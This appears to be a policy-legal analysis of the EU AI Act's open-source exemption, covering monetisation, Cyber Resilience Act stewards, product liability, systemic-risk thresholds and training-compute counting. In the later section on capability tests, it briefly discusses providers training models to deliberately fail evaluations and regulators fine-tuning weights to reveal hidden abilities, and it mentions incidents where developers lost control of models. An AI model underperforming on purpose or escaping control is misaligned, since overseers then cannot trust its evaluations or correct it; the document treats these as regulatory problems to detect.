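The provider of an open general-purpose model can lose the AI Act's exemption by making money from the model. This condition comes from recital 103, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, and does not appear in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). Under the recital, AI components "provided against a price or otherwise monetised" should not benefit from the open-source exceptions. Its examples of monetisation include technical support and other services related to the component, including those offered through a software platform. Using personal data also counts, unless the only purpose is to improve security, compatibility or interoperability.

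These examples closely match the signs of commercial activity in the 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act, so the AI Act's negotiators probably borrowed them. The final Cyber Resilience Act treats paid support as a sign of commercial activity only if the price exceeds the developer's costs, but recital 103 of the AI Act has no such limit. Read literally, the recital would deny the exemption to any company that sells support for its open model or charges for online access to it, as many companies that release weights do.

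*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that the wording makes the meaning of "open source" uncertain. The usual definitions have never required software to be free of charge, and companies have sold open-source programs for decades.

### What the Commission counts as monetisation

In paragraphs 85 to 89 of its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission reads the recital more narrowly. It says the exemption requires that nobody has to pay for access, use, modification or distribution. The Commission attributes this rule to recital 103, although the recital does not put it that way. The guidelines give four examples of monetisation:

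- a dual licence that is free for academics but requires payment for commercial use, or for use above a certain scale;
- paid support or other services that are inseparable from the model or its security, if the model would not work or be accessible without them;
- a requirement to buy support, training or maintenance in order to get the model;
- hosting the model only on the provider's own website, if users have to pay for access or see paid advertisements there.

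Programmers also use "dual licensing" for a different arrangement. A company offers a program to everyone, including businesses, under a copyleft licence such as the GPL, and sells a second licence to customers who want to keep their changes secret. The Commission's example does not cover this, because businesses can use the program without paying. A provider that did the same with a model could argue that the paid licence is an optional extra, but the guidelines do not settle the point.

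The hosting example applies even to a free download if the provider's own site is the only source and carries advertisements. If the provider also uploads a copy to a public repository, the example should no longer apply, because under recital 103 using an open repository is not monetisation in itself. It is less clear whether a copy uploaded by someone else, which an open licence allows, has the same effect.

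Paragraph 87 of the guidelines treats a demand for personal data like a demand for money. The provider loses the exemption unless it processes the data only for the security of the model and gains nothing commercially from it. This is stricter than the recital, which also permits processing for compatibility and interoperability. If a developer required users to send reports, linked to their accounts, on which graphics chips make the model crash, that would be acceptable under the recital but not under the guidelines.

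Optional services do not count as monetisation. A provider can sell support, plug-ins, update systems and premium versions of the model with advanced features, as long as people can use the open model freely without buying anything.

The Commission's position is hard to reconcile with a recital that names technical support and related services. Its best argument is that the recital concerns monetised components, and a company that sells optional support monetises the support rather than the model. The Commission reasons the same way about support under the Cyber Resilience Act. A literal reading of the recital would also leave the exemption mainly to universities and charities, although recital 102 cites the economic growth expected from open models. However, EU courts usually read exceptions narrowly, which favours the literal reading. A provider could reply that a recital cannot add a condition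 that is not in the article, and Article 53(2) does not require providers to give up income.

The recital makes an exception for transactions between microenterprises, which EU law defines as businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. Both parties must be this small, so a five-person start-up that sells its model to a hospital does not benefit. The guidelines do not cover what happens if the start-up also sells the model to a two-person design studio. The exemption applies to a whole model and would be difficult to apply customer by customer.

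### Six business models under both laws

The table below assumes a general-purpose model without systemic risk and with enough published information to pass the AI Act's disclosure test. It also assumes a licence such as Apache 2.0, except in the research-only case. For the Cyber Resilience Act, it assumes that the release counts as software with openly shared source code.

| Business model | AI Act exemption | Cyber Resilience Act | Main doubt |
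|---|---|---|---|
| Free weights, paid hosted service | Applies | Company is probably a steward | Recital 103 names related services |
| Free weights, stronger paid model | Applies to the free model only | Steward of the free model; manufacturer of the paid one if customers download it | Whether charging for updates makes the free model commercial |
| Free for research only | Does not apply | Manufacturer, if the supply is commercial | When a research release is commercial |
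| Free download after registration | Depends on how the provider uses the data | Depends on how the provider uses the data | Whether code behind a form is "openly shared" |
| Foundation funded by donations | Applies | Foundation is probably a steward | Whether the AI Act covers the release at all |
| Free weights to sell chips or cloud services | Applies | Company is probably a steward | How closely the model may be tied to the sales |

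The assumption about software may not hold. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, which the European Commission's March 2026 draft guidance explains as source code or machine code. Weights are numbers that a program uses, not instructions, so a weights file on its own may fall outside the Act. A release that includes an open program for running the model is more likely to be covered. The final guidance does not settle how the two laws interact, and Orrick reports that the Commission may address this later.

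A company that releases a model's weights and also sells access to a hosted version keeps the AI Act exemption, because people can download the weights and run the model elsewhere. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the hosted service is usually not a product. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the final guidance as excluding software that runs remotely if the user merely accesses it. The download could still count as commercial if the company used it to sell the service. For example, a desktop program that comes with the weights and offers to send difficult questions to a paid server would resemble the draft guidance's free VPN app, which is commercial because its users can buy access to extra servers.

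If a provider releases one model for free and sells a stronger one, the AI Act requires full documentation for the paid model but not for the free one. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission treats free and paid editions as separate products even when their code is nearly identical, so the case for separating two models with different weights is stronger. If customers can reach the paid model only through an API, the provider may not have a manufacturer's duties for it under the Cyber Resilience Act.

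The two laws treat paid updates differently. Paragraph 88 of the AI Act guidelines lists update systems among the optional extras a provider may charge for. Under the March draft, however, a publisher that reserves regular updates and guaranteed security fixes for donors is charging a price. A company that publishes its weights for free and sells later fixes could keep the AI Act exemption and still be a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act.

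A model released for research use only fails the AI Act's licence test whether or not anyone pays for it. It is not open source under the Cyber Resilience Act either, so that Act's special rules for open-source software do not apply. The Cyber Resilience Act still covers the model only if it is supplied commercially. A company that gives researchers a free edition to attract paying customers is probably acting commercially, while a university that posts a model for other academics probably isn't.

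Suppose a provider asks users to register with their name, employer and email address. It keeps the AI Act exemption if it uses these details only to verify users for security reasons. If it passes them to its sales team, it loses the exemption, and the software also becomes commercial under the Cyber Resilience Act. Even registration used only for security may be a problem under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the March draft does not treat source code shared on a "restricted or conditional basis" as openly shared. The AI Act guidelines expressly allow user verification, but the draft's section on open source does not mention it.

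A foundation keeps the AI Act exemption if donations are voluntary. Neither recital 103 nor the guidelines give non-profits special treatment, so a foundation that made users register and then sent them fundraising letters would lose the exemption. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the same foundation would probably remain a steward, provided its source code still counted as openly shared and it spent its earnings after costs on non-profit objectives.

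A chipmaker might give away a model because people who run it need chips. The chipmaker keeps the AI Act exemption as long as they can buy those chips from anyone. A licence that allowed the model to run only on the company's own hardware would not qualify, because it would restrict use. The March draft has a similar example for the Cyber Resilience Act, in which a company that sells an operating system and publishes free libraries for the system's users is the libraries' steward rather than their manufacturer.

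The result changes if a device depends on the model. The draft treats a printer and its separately downloaded drivers as a single product, because the printer cannot work without them. By the same reasoning, a speech model that a smart speaker needs to interpret voice commands would be part of the speaker.

The chips and cloud case shows a weakness in both tests. A cloud company may earn far more from a free model than a start-up earns by charging €10 for a download, but only the start-up clearly monetises its model. Counting every indirect benefit would be too broad, because almost any company that releases a model hopes to gain something from it, if only a better reputation.

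### What the commercial tests decide

A developer has a manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act only if its activity is commercial. Monetisation has a narrower role in the AI Act, where it affects only whether a provider that is already regulated gets some relief. A company that earns nothing from an open model still has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

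Earning money therefore has more serious consequences under the Cyber Resilience Act than under the AI Act. A developer that starts charging for a free program may take on all of a manufacturer's duties, whereas a provider that starts charging for an open AI model loses only its relief from documentation and from appointing an EU representative. The Cyber Resilience Act probably gives developers a stronger incentive to disguise a business as a free project.

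The difference is less clear in the text than in practice. Article 3(10) of the AI Act also defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A university could argue that posting a model is not a commercial activity, and that the Act's duties for model providers therefore do not apply to it.

A footnote in the AI Act guidelines gives this argument some support. While drafting, the Commission raised the threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOP. It explained that the models it had listed below that threshold came from academic groups and research non-profits, and were "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". But the AI Act has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act's recital 18, which says that supplying unmonetised open-source software is not a commercial activity. If that rule applied to AI models,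 Article 53(2) would have almost nothing left to exempt. So the university's argument is more convincing for non-commercial research bodies than for companies that give models away.

The monetisation test also fits poorly with the AI Act's reasons for the exemption. One reason is that open models are transparent, but charging for a download does not make the published weights or documentation less informative. The test makes more sense as a way to limit the exemption to developers with little income. Even then it is crude, because it can exempt a rich company that gives its model away while excluding a poorer one that may need to charge.

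The Cyber Resilience Act also has an intermediate role, the steward, but the AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models. The closest text is recital 89, which offers advice on model cards but expressly excludes general-purpose models.

### Liability when an open model causes harm

Commercial activity also affects who has to compensate people harmed by software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files.

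Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion is binding because it is in an article, unlike the AI Act's monetisation test.

The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December 2026", and the European Parliament's summary still gives that date. The old directive continues to cover products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product placed on the market on that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this by changing the date.

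The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's adopted *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explain its open-source exclusion. The directive should apply if people pay for the software with money, or with personal data that the supplier uses for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. Putting software in an open repository does not in itself make it commercial. Non-profits are also normally outside the directive, unless they supply software commercially. This may be less generous than the Commission's reading of the Cyber Resilience Act, under which a non-profit can monetise its software and remain a steward.

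A free product can also be commercial. The recitals give the example of products given away in a sponsoring campaign. An injured person could compare this to a cloud company releasing a free model to attract customers. That company could keep its AI Act exemption and still be liable for defects.

The directive also covers hosted services, since its recitals treat software, including an AI system, as a product whether it runs on a user's device or in the cloud. A company that publishes a model's weights and also sells access to the model through its own servers may therefore face claims over the paid service, even though the Cyber Resilience Act usually excludes such services.

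Bare weights are harder to classify. The recitals name AI systems but not models, and they exclude information, including "the mere source code of software". A court could treat a weights file as information. But the directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item that a manufacturer integrates into a product or connects to it. That definition is broad enough to include a model inside a talking toy.

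Suppose a foundation publishes a model free of charge, a toy maker builds it into a doll, and the doll tells a child to swallow a battery. If the doll is defective, the child's family can claim against the toy maker. They cannot claim against the foundation under the directive, because it did not supply the model commercially. If a company had sold the model to the toy maker instead, the family could potentially claim against both.

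Licences cannot remove this liability. Apache 2.0 and MIT both disclaim responsibility for damage, but Article 15 prevents a manufacturer from relying on such a term against an injured person.

The AI Act exemption may make a claim harder to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, but an exempt provider doesn't have to write the technical documentation that would describe the model's training and tests. The directive partly makes up for this. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect unless the manufacturer rebuts it.

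### A steward for AI models

There appears to be no published proposal for a steward of AI models. In 2023 Open Future, the research group EleutherAI, Hugging Face and other organisations asked for lighter duties for open developers, but did not suggest a separate role. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* describes the requirements they wanted as "proportionate".

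The *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes tiered standards for release. Developers of less capable models would face few restrictions, while developers of more advanced ones would have to provide stronger evidence of safety before publishing their weights. The response also warns against simply applying open-source policy to advanced models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published and users can easily remove the safeguards.

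The Commission has continued to support stewards for ordinary software. In June 2026 it published *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy*, which the Eclipse Foundation welcomed for reinforcing the idea that open-source projects need lasting, professional support. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI welcomes the European Union’s “Tech Sovereignty” package* says that OSI and several foundations had worried that stewards could be too difficult to set up and run in Europe. If established software foundations struggle with the role, new organisations for AI models could find it harder still.

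Some of a software steward's duties could transfer to AI fairly easily. OpenSSF summarises the duties as adopting a security strategy, reporting vulnerabilities and cooperating with authorities. A model's steward could publish a contact address for reports of dangerous behaviour, retest the model when new attacks appear, and keep its model card up to date. It could also report serious incidents it learns about and put warnings on the download page.

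Other duties would work less well. The maintainers of a software library can correct a few lines of code and send the change to every project that uses the library. A model's steward would usually have to train a new version, and people who preferred the old one could keep it. The steward also could not answer for versions whose safeguards other people had removed. The Centre for Future Generations reports that thousands of such versions are already available on Hugging Face. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should release advanced models with open weights, so the steward's policy would have no agreed benchmark.

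The company that trained the model would be the obvious candidate for steward, because it knows the most about the model and has the staff to fix it. Under the Commission's reading of the Cyber Resilience Act, a company can already be the steward of a library it wrote for its own products and publishes for free.

But much of the justification for lighter duties disappears when a company has trained the model itself. Legislators created the software steward role largely for foundations that support code written by many people and have little money. A company that spends millions of euros on training can afford to document the work. It is also often the only party that knows what data it used, how much computing power the training took and which tests the model failed. Since software stewards are exempt from fines, copying the role unchanged would protect a large AI company from fines if it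 withheld this information.

A model hub such as Hugging Face can remove files and pass on warnings, but it would also be a poor steward because it hosts far too many models to test each one and usually knows little about how their developers trained them.

The role of steward would suit a foundation that takes over a model after its developer stops supporting it. The foundation could run new tests and publish corrected versions, while the developer would remain responsible for documenting the original training. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) describes stewards as organisations that support open-source projects without directly commercialising them, and such a foundation would fit that description.

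The case is less clear for a non-profit that trains its own models. It has the same knowledge as a company but less money, so it might deserve simpler paperwork and protection from fines. However, it might not want to be a steward. The AI Act already exempts it from most documentation if its model qualifies as open, so a steward's duties to test the model, report incidents and maintain a safety policy would add to its work.

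## How systemic-risk classification cancels the exemption

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the AI Act both exclude general-purpose models with systemic risk from the open-source exemption. A provider of such a model does not qualify even if it publishes the weights under Apache 2.0, charges nothing for them and explains clearly how to use them. Whether a model belongs in this category depends on its capabilities, its impact and the computing power used to train it, regardless of its licence.

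Under the Act, a risk counts as systemic only if it arises specifically from what the most capable general-purpose models can do. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that use the models.

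### Two routes into the category

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51* (2024), a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. It also has systemic risk if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act says that technical tools, including benchmarks, should show whether a model has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission does not appear to have specified any yet. The Act therefore presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider shows otherwise. Recital 111 calls this an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks. Although the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026,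 describes the law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", in practice the trigger is still the amount of computation used in training.

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but a model trained with less may have them too. An efficient open model that matched the best closed ones would have systemic risk under the first condition, even without a Commission decision, and its provider would lose the exemption.

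That provider would not have to notify the European Commission, however. The Commission explains in a footnote to its guidelines that providers currently have to notify it only if their training compute exceeds the threshold or if they make a very large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A provider below the threshold would probably treat its model as exempt until the Commission told it otherwise.

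### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission then. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider arrived at it.

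*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a similar trigger, the point at which a developer commits resources to the main training run. It also recommends a clearer rule on how certain a developer must be that it will pass the threshold.

A provider with a lower estimate has to keep counting training compute after release, because the Commission treats any further training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, publishes the weights and claims the exemption. Six months later it improves the model with another 3 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The company then has to notify the Commission and can no longer rely on the exemption.

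Along with its notification, a provider can argue that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results and advises providers to add details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

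This route could help developers of open-weight models, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. The Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" to change as models improve. A provider whose model was trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore submit test results showing that the model is well behind the leading ones. The guidelines do not say how far behind it must be, or whether being behind still helps if the model can already assist with serious cyberattacks.

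A provider cannot rebut systemic-risk classification by citing its safeguards. According to the Commission, a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. An open-weight developer therefore could not escape classification by pointing to refusal training, which users can remove anyway.

Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the model leaves the systemic-risk category when the provider learns of the decision, and the open-source exemption should then be available again. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

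### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a body of independent experts. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria it has to consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or related figures such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
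- the types of input and output, with biological sequences among the examples;
- benchmark results and other evidence of capabilities, including autonomy and access to tools;
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

The two criteria on users fit open-weight models badly. A company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers need not register with anyone, so thousands of businesses could depend on an open model whose provider has no registered users. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one company may download a model many times while another makes a single copy for all its offices. For an open model, the Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on capabilities.

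After a designation, the provider's extra duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. If a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, its duties date back to when the model met the condition, and it risks a fine.

### Openness is no defence

The European Commission says in its FAQ that providers of models with systemic risk "must comply with all obligations regardless of whether the model is open-source". They have to write both sets of documentation and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They also take on the duties in Article 55, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

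A provider would probably not escape the systemic-risk category with the argument that openness itself reduces the risk because outside researchers can find flaws that a closed developer would miss. Outside scrutiny is at best a form of mitigation, and the Commission does not accept mitigations as grounds for leaving the category. A permissive licence also does not make a model less capable.

The sudden change at the threshold is harder to defend. Two open models may be almost equally capable, but if one was trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with 1.01 × 10^25, the first provider can skip the technical documentation, while the second has to write it and also assess and reduce systemic risks.

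### Estimating training compute

The annex to the guidelines describes two methods. A provider with records of its hardware can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Outsiders rarely have those figures, so they usually estimate from the model's size and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trained on. To process a token, the network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

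The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and defines P as the total number of parameters. Many large models are instead "mixtures of experts", which pass each token through only part of the network. For these, P should be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token, because the Commission's more general formula counts the operations the model performs in training.

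Take a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token. Its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under half the threshold. Using the total parameter count would give 4.8 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model well above it.

For systemic risk, however, the Commission counts more than the operations that adjust the weights. As a general rule, a provider should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the compute that other models used to write its training data. Suppose a dense model with 200 billion parameters generated 15 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens. Generating text does not involve adjusting any weights, so it takes only two operations per parameter for each token:

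2 × (200 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

If that text is not public, the total is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The result depends heavily on how the developer produced the data and whether anyone else can get it:

| Source of the 15 trillion tokens | Compute added | Total | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text by people, or generated text that is public | 0 | 4.8 × 10^24 | No |
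| Private text from a 20-billion-parameter model | 6 × 10^23 | 5.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Private text from a 200-billion-parameter model | 6 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The best half of 30 trillion private tokens from the 200-billion-parameter model | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.68 × 10^25 | Yes |

The last row follows from paragraph 120, which includes generated data that the developer discards, because the developer could not have selected the best half without generating the rest.

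A total of 1.08 × 10^25 is close enough to the threshold that an honest error could put a provider's estimate below it. Paragraph 123 of the guidelines accepts an estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%, so a provider whose true figure is 1.08 × 10^25 could report as little as 8.3 × 10^24. The guidelines do not cover cases where the margin of error includes the threshold. A provider whose estimate falls just below the threshold would be wise to notify the Commission anyway, because Article 51(2) refers to the actual amount of computation.

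### The reasons for the counting rules

Recital 111 expressly counts the computation used to generate synthetic data as training compute. Without this rule, a developer could use a large model to write training text, train a smaller model on it and report only the compute used for the second step. The rule also appears to cover much of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers to a problem and training favours the better ones. Those answers are also synthetic data, and they are rarely public.

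The Commission excludes the compute behind public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell such data from other text on the internet. That is sensible for a developer who collects web pages, some of which a chatbot wrote. But the exclusion is broad enough to cover data that the developer generated and published itself. The company in the example could reduce its total from 1.08 × 10^25 to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP by releasing its 15 trillion tokens, without changing the model.

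Publication would at least let outsiders inspect the data. It would also give competitors an expensive dataset for free, which should deter many companies. The guidelines do not cover a provider that publishes the data only after training, when it may already have had to notify the Commission.

When a developer uses distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, the compute used to train the parent model does not count either. Training the 200-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the parent above the threshold, but none of that compute would count towards the smaller model.

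The Commission gives no reason for this exclusion. One good reason is that a company may distil one parent into ten small models, some of which run on phones. If the parent's training compute were counted each time, all ten would be presumed to have systemic risk. A developer who distils someone else's model may also not know how much compute that model's training took. But a distilled model can gain much of the parent's ability, which the compute count does not reflect. If the generated text is public, an open model could learn a great deal from a parent with systemic risk and still count as a 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP model.

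Paragraph 122 also excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Counting them would give developers a reason to test less. Failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, do not count either.

A company that starts from another developer's open weights and becomes the provider of the resulting model must include the compute that produced those weights in its count. This does not affect most companies, because small modifications do not make them providers.

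None of these rules covers computation after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and chooses the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing regime with a training-compute threshold attaches duties to this kind of computation. It gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if the model could use more computation at run time. With an open-weight model, the user decides how much computation to use for each answer, so the provider cannot know how capable the model will be in use.

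### ESM3 and the limits of "general-purpose"

A model can be classified as having systemic risk only if it is a general-purpose model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a protein-design model whose status as a general-purpose model is in question. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's amino acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The two larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion, are available only through the developer's servers, which filter requests for safety.

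Protein design helps researchers develop vaccines and drugs, but it could also help someone make a biological weapon. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing and weaponising the agent.

Their ratings are subjective, as they acknowledge, and nobody has tested them by experiment. They also cite researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. An attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. But if the steps of an attack are independent, doubling the chance of success at four of them makes the whole attack sixteen times as likely to succeed, though the chance may remain very small.

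It is unclear whether ESM3 is general-purpose under the Act. A general-purpose model must have "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but the Act does not specify whether tasks within a single field are enough. Recital 98 supports classifying ESM3 as general-purpose, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data as general. Recital 99 weighs against this, because its examples are models that produce text, audio, images or video.

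The Commission's guidelines give less support for treating ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Their rule of thumb requires 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, images or video, whereas ESM3 works with amino acids. The guidelines also list a model trained only to simulate "physical systems" as an example of one outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest ESM3 model, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, exceeds the Commission's compute threshold of 10^23. But their number is probably for the largest version. They give the training data as 771 billion tokens, and for a model of 1.4 billion parameters the standard formula then yields about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The smallest model would have needed to go through its data about fifteen times to reach the threshold. This model, which is the downloadable version, therefore probably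 fails both parts of the Commission's rule of thumb, which makes it even less likely to count as general-purpose than the paper suggests.

Annex XIII nevertheless names biological sequences as a type of input and output to consider, and recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development. Qureshi and colleagues take this as evidence that the legislators had biological risks in mind. They propose four remedies:

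- The Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 under the current Act.
- It could revise its guidelines so that a wide range of tasks within one field is enough.
- The legislators could amend Article 51 to allow the designation of models that are not general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls or the proposed Biotech Act.

They consider designation the easiest short-term step and would combine it with a revision of the guidelines. The guidelines leave some room for this, because paragraph 20 allows for exceptional models that fail the rule of thumb but are still general-purpose. But the developer could challenge a designation in court, arguing that protein design is one field, however many tasks it contains, and that the Commission's own guidelines imply as much. An amendment would be legally safer but much slower.

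The larger, closed versions of ESM3 seem to fall outside the general-purpose category for the same reason as the open one, so false openness is not what keeps the model outside the rules. If ESM3 did count as a general-purpose model, the free version would lose the exemption even without systemic risk, because it is available only for academic and research purposes, a restriction that would disqualify its licence under the Commission's test.

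### Compute or capability as the trigger

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks and developers can calculate it. In their view, examining those models more closely then requires other evidence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that a compute threshold is objective and allows authorities to intervene early.

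Early intervention matters most for open models, because nobody can recall published weights. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but may test the finished model just days before release.

Compute also has serious weaknesses as a measure of danger. Better algorithms and training data let newer models do more with the same compute, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. As training runs grow, it also catches more models that are no longer among the most advanced. Distillation and longer reasoning further weaken the link between compute and danger.

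Authorities also cannot easily check the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing thresholds rely on what developers report. Open weights make verification slightly easier, because anyone can count the parameters. But the weights do not show the number of training tokens or the origin of the data, which decide the result in the worked example.

A capability test comes closer to measuring what the law is about. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, suggests how to build one. Evaluators would run many models through a set of existing benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so principal components analysis, a statistical method, can reduce the scores to one or a few measures of general capability.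 Regulators could then use these measures to decide whether a model is among the most advanced.

Hobbhahn and colleagues want an expert group to oversee the choice of benchmarks and recommend updating the method every six months. They also propose measures against companies that deliberately lower their models' scores, for example by training a model to fail selected tests or submitting it without the tools and instructions that bring out its full ability.

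Deliberate underperformance is easier to detect in open-weight models. Once the weights are public, the AI Office and independent researchers can test the model without asking the provider, and can fine-tune it to reveal hidden abilities. But by then other people also have copies, so a capability test for open models would have to take place before release, when the authorities depend on the provider for access.

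A single score based on what most benchmarks have in common might also miss a model that has average general ability but is unusually good at hacking or biology. Separate tests for each danger would catch more such models, but they need specialists. The unit that evaluates models for the EU had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh object to both kinds of trigger and criticise the AI Act for limiting systemic risk to the most advanced models. In finance, systemic risk comes mainly from the connections between institutions. By analogy, a fairly weak model could cause widespread discrimination if many employers and banks relied on it, while a very capable model with few users might cause little harm.

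Their point is persuasive for harms such as biased hiring, which don't require a frontier model. It is less useful for deciding when to withdraw the open-source exemption. A provider of open weights cannot foresee how many banks will adopt its model, and might acquire new duties because of other companies' choices. The risk from weapons and cyberattacks depends more on what the model can do than on how many people use it.

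The best arrangement would have the authorities use compute to identify early which models to examine, then use capability tests to decide which of those have systemic risk. The Act already works this way above the compute threshold, where a provider can use benchmark results to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. Below it, the Commission has to find capable models by itself. A second, lower threshold that triggered only a notification and a set of tests before release would bring distilled and unusually efficient open models to the Commission's attention without imposing the full duties on all of them.

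### Designations, alerts and changes to the threshold

As of early December 2026, no model designation, scientific panel alert or formal move to change the threshold appears to be public. Models may still be in the category, because a model above 10^25 FLOP enters it through the presumption, and the Commission only has to act if the provider contests this or fails to notify.

The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025. MLex reported in 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during that first year, before it could impose fines. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026, two months before that year ended.

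artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains how an alert works. The panel can issue one, by simple majority, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The AI Office can then request documents from the provider and evaluate the model, and the Commission can designate it.

The panel has so far concentrated on other problems. On 9 October 2026 the European Commission called a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. On 23 November the panel discussed future work on evaluations and on cyber, biological and other risks. The report mentions no alert about any model,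 open or not.

Three civil society organisations, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, have sent an open letter to EU leaders about the AI Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the threshold or add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. No formula adjusts the threshold automatically. Erben and colleagues suggest regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and experts.

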